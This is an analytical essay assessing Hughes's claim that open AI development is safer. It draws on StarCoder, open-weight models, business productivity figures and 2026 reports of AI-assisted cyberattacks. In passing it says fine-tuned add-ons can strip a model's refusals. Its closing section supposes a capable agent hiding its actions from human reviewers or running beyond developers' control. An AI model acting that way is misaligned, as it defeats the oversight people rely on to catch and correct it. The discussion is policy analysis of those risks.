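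Hugging Face has since released a third edition, *The Stack v3*, which it collected directly from GitHub. The full collection has code from 224 million repositories, and programmers can still look up their code and ask for its removal. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, removals take effect in later patch releases, so there is still a delay after a request. The new edition also adds labels for groups of near-identical files, which Hugging Face could use to more easily find copies of a file whose author has opted out.

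## Hughes's argument that open AI is safer

In April 2024, about six weeks after BigCode released StarCoder2, Hughes published his fullest case for the way the project worked. On ServiceNow's website, Hughes (2024), in *The future needs open innovation in AI*, argued that open development makes AI safer as well as speeding up innovation. The safety argument has four steps:

1. A few companies are building the most advanced models as closed systems, whose inner workings and effects on society the public cannot review.
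2. These companies warn that open systems invite misuse, but closed systems carry the same risks, such as bias and malware generation.
3. What reduces the risks is transparency, auditing and the guardrails that developers build in response.
4. On these, "open systems win, hands down".

The essay is short and cites no research, so readers have to supply much of the argument themselves. It ends with an invitation to learn about ServiceNow's products.

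Hughes also worries about concentrated power. He asks who is building generative AI and for whom, and warns of "repeating the tragedy of the internet". He doesn't explain the tragedy, and in the same sentence he praises the internet as a research tool that became a source of creativity once it opened to the world. He presumably means that a few companies came to dominate it. In late 2024 he told the AI Alliance that there was "no room for a winner-take-all approach". This is mainly a point about competition. A market with many suppliers may be fairer and less exposed to one company's mistakes, but rivalry can also push companies to release models before testing them properly.

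Hughes's motto, according to his AI Alliance biography, is "Transparency is the new compute". Compute is the processing power used to train models, and its cost has limited who can build the best ones. Openness can spare other teams from repeating expensive work, and this reading of the motto is closer to the biography's picture of people inspecting and sharing data, tools and models. The motto is doubtful as a literal claim, since StarCoder needed a great deal of compute even though BigCode ran the project openly.

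### What outsiders can inspect

The first step in Hughes's argument is only partly right. Anyone with access to a closed model can test its answers for bias or see whether it will write malware. But they can't examine its weights or training data, so they have trouble finding the cause of a fault or checking the developer's claims about the data.

BigCode allowed both kinds of check. Stanford CRFM's *BigCode/HuggingFace/ServiceNow* (2024), a transparency report from a Stanford University research centre, credited StarCoder's developers with disclosing the size of its training data, 783 gigabytes of code in 86 programming languages. The data was also public, so outsiders could examine it directly.

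ServiceNow billed StarCoder as open-access, open-science and open-governance, and these forms of openness affect safety differently.

| What is open | What outsiders gain | What it does to the risk of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | They can run, study and change the model on their own computers | The developer can no longer monitor use or withdraw the model |
| Training data | They can look for bias, private material and copied work | Others can train a similar model, if they can afford the computing |
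| Governance | They can see decisions and try to influence them | Little direct effect |

Much of the transparency in Hughes's argument comes from open data and open governance, while most of the added danger comes from open weights. This matters because many of today's "open" models offer only the weights. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) put Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi in this group. Lambert reserved "open source" for models whose developers also release the training data and code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2.

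Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has long advocated open technology, reached a similar result. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), it compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none came with the description of its training data that the definition requires.

Open weights have some value for auditing because researchers can examine the model's internals and test it without the developer's permission or fear of losing access. But Hughes's argument is much stronger for a project like BigCode than for a company that publishes weights and little else. Even at BigCode, ServiceNow and Hugging Face kept the final say.

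### Misuse after release

The second step of Hughes's argument is right that open and closed models carry the same kinds of risk, but that doesn't make the risks equally large. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use and ban accounts. It can also fix a flaw for every user at once.

The main objection to open weights is that their developer permanently gives up all of these controls. Nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded, even if the model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought. Users can also train away the model's safeguards or ignore its licence.

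Open models are useful to businesses because they can be cheap to adapt, but this can also make their safeguards cheap to remove. The software company VMware adapted StarCoder to its preferred coding style by training a small add-on, according to ServiceNow's case study of BigCode. The add-on was 150 megabytes, about 0.2% of the size of the full model. Someone can use the same technique to teach a model to stop refusing harmful requests, and post the add-on for others.

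The third step of Hughes's argument is weakest where it groups guardrails with transparency and auditing. Openness helps with transparency and auditing, but guardrails are easier to keep in place on a closed model. Hughes describes controls that run from the user's prompt to the model's output, with people checking the results. ServiceNow can impose these because it runs the model for its customers. It could put the same controls around a closed model, and anyone who downloads an open model's weights gets the model without them.

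Supporters of open release reply that an open model's risks should be judged against what people can already do. An attacker without an open model can try to trick a closed one, pay for illicit access to it or use ordinary hacking tools. If an open model adds little to these options, withholding it mainly hurts honest users. Hughes's remark about "the same risks" points towards this argument, but he gives no evidence about how much an open model adds.

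### Evidence from 2026

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones by counting the days they took to match earlier closed models' scores. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months in September, using data from METR, a research group that tests how long a task AI models can complete. It measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need. The length that closed models could manage half the time was doubling every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long:

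2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

For tasks of under eight hours, Mozilla found that either kind of model would do.

A lag this short gives some support to the case for openness, because a single company that keeps its weights private will usually delay the spread of a capability by only months before another company releases a model that has it. But those months can be valuable. When a closed model becomes able to find a new class of software flaw, its developer can restrict that ability while others repair their systems. Once an open model catches up, anyone can use the ability without restrictions. General scores are also only a rough guide to the lag in a dangerous skill, which could be shorter or longer than the overall lag.

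Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published more direct evidence on 24 November 2026, reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency said attacks had become faster and less expensive largely because of widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers offer illicit access to models that run on a provider's computers. The hacking software, originally made for testing an organisation's own defences, lets an AI agent search for weaknesses and exploit them. The most prominent of these programs, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October.

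Supporters of open models can point out that some attackers were getting access through the resellers, so a ban on open weights would not have cut them off. The NCSC also found that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that their tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would lack. It thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

Critics can point to the word "cheap", because attacks that cost less will happen more often, even if there is nothing new about them. The NCSC found that the new tools worked faster and searched more exhaustively than human attackers without them, and cost little to run at scale. A provider can also close a reseller's account once it discovers it, but nobody can switch off a model on an attacker's own computer. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, has warned that AI will probably help attackers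 more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature. His warning counts against the hope that open models will help both sides equally.

Martin's report has no breakdown of how many attacks used open models, so the models' contribution is hard to measure. They probably add something, mostly by lowering costs and removing the provider who could intervene. That makes "hands down" too strong, though it does not settle whether the benefits of open weights are worth the risk.

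Hughes was also generalising from a much weaker model. StarCoder failed most of the short Python problems in HumanEval and could take in at most 8,192 tokens (fragments of words and code) at a time. Mozilla estimated that by September 2026 the best closed models could do tasks that would take a person 8 to 12 hours, and that open models were about four months behind. An attacker in 2023 had little to gain from StarCoder, so BigCode's experience is a poor guide to the risks of releasing a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro.

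### StarCoder in ServiceNow's products

Hughes also supports his case with StarCoder's commercial success. ServiceNow fine-tuned three StarCoder models on data from its platform and its own advice on writing scripts, then used them in Now Assist, the generative AI features it sells.

In July 2023, ServiceNow described the model behind its new features as proprietary and as a customised version of StarCoder, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). StarCoder's licence permits this. The example therefore supports the claim that open models are useful to business, but Now Assist customers did not get the transparency that Hughes values in BigCode.

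Hughes wrote that the fine-tuned models had "reportedly" increased developer productivity and speed of innovation by 52%. ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, had given the same figure in January 2024, when he presented the company's results to financial analysts. According to CRN's *ServiceNow CEO*, he said that ServiceNow's own developers had been generating code from text for several months and that this had raised "developer innovation speed" by that amount. He did not define innovation speed, which could mean anything from lines of code written to features finished.

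ServiceNow does not appear to have published a method for the figure. It is unclear how many developers the company studied, for how long, or whether it compared them with colleagues who worked without the tool. The claim became firmer with repetition. Hughes's essay widened it from "innovation speed" to both speed and productivity, but qualified it with "reportedly". The later AI Alliance biography refers to a "documented 50% boost" in productivity but cites no source.

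In another case study, about its own use of Now Assist, ServiceNow estimated a much lower productivity gain of 10%, based on the hours its developers saved. The study is undated and does not name the model, so it may cover a different period or group of developers, but it at least ties the gain to hours saved. A ten-hour job would take about 6.6 hours with a 52% increase in speed, and about 9.1 hours with a 10% increase.

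The BigCode case study, which names no author, adds that StarCoder had a 30% acceptance rate at Sourcegraph, the company behind the coding assistant Cody, meaning that programmers accepted 30% of the assistant's suggestions. Sourcegraph's *Introducing enhancements to Code Search and Cody* gives 30% as the highest daily rate reached, up from an initial 15% in June 2023. Sourcegraph gave StarCoder much of the credit, but the company had also improved how Cody decided when to make a suggestion and how long to make it, so some of the gain came from Cody's own software.

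Programmers can accept a suggestion and then rewrite or delete it, so the acceptance rate is a weak measure of time saved and of productivity. ServiceNow's own rates illustrate this. *Now on Now* (2024), a ServiceNow session description, gives 38% for the company's developers, while the case study that reports the 10% productivity gain gives 48%.

In August 2024, Sourcegraph replaced StarCoder with DeepSeek-V2 in the free and Pro versions of Cody. The number of characters those users accepted rose by 58%, partly because of other changes to the software, according to Sev (2024), in *Improving Cody Autocomplete*. DeepSeek-V2 is also an open-weight model, so the switch supports Hughes's view that businesses can benefit from open models, but not the idea that StarCoder kept its lead. None of these figures is evidence about safety, since a model can save programmers time and still be easy to misuse.

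### ServiceNow's interest in openness

ServiceNow earns its money from software that runs on top of models, so it benefits when good models are cheap and come from many suppliers. Open models also give it an alternative if a closed supplier raises its prices. So Hughes's opposition to a winner-take-all market closely matches his employer's interests, though he may well hold the view for other reasons.

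ServiceNow has never relied on open models alone. In the essay, Hughes calls its approach "hybrid", meaning it combines outside collaborations with in-house development. The company also offered customers access to OpenAI's models alongside its own when it launched Now Assist in 2023, according to APMdigest.

ServiceNow has since made more prominent use of closed models. In Anthropic's *ServiceNow chooses Claude to power customer apps and increase internal productivity* (2026), the two companies announced that Claude would be the default model for Build Agent, ServiceNow's tool for creating apps. ServiceNow was also giving Claude to its more than 29,000 employees, and a Claude coding assistant to its engineers. It added OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to its platform as well. ServiceNow evidently did not think a model had to be open for customers to use it safely. This doesn't refute Hughes, who could reply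 that closed models would be safer still if outsiders could inspect them. But ServiceNow had chosen a closed model as the default for writing code for apps, which is close to the job it first gave StarCoder.

### Risks that Hughes leaves out

In his essay, Hughes discusses bias, malware and misuse by "bad actors", and worries about a few companies controlling the technology. In the interview, he mentions "potential risks" only in general terms. He does not discuss misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) or people losing control of such systems in either text.

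His closest remark is about keeping a "human in the loop" to check what a model does. Human review can catch ordinary mistakes in a business product, but it is a weaker safeguard against a capable agent that hides what it is doing or works too fast for anyone to follow.

Open weights let independent researchers look inside a model for signs of unintended goals without having to rely on its developer's tests. But if a model turns out to be misaligned after release, its developer cannot shut down the copies others have downloaded. Hughes's four steps deal with models that produce bad output and people who misuse them, and he would need to extend the argument to cover misaligned models.

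Hughes does not appear to have updated the argument in a newer essay or talk. The latest statement of his views, his AI Alliance biography from the second half of 2025, adds a commitment to "strong safety guardrails" but does not describe any. His standards work touches on one newer danger, prompt injection, which NLIP's security rules cover. He has not said publicly whether the rise of capable agents or attackers' use of open models in 2026 has changed his mind about releasing weights.
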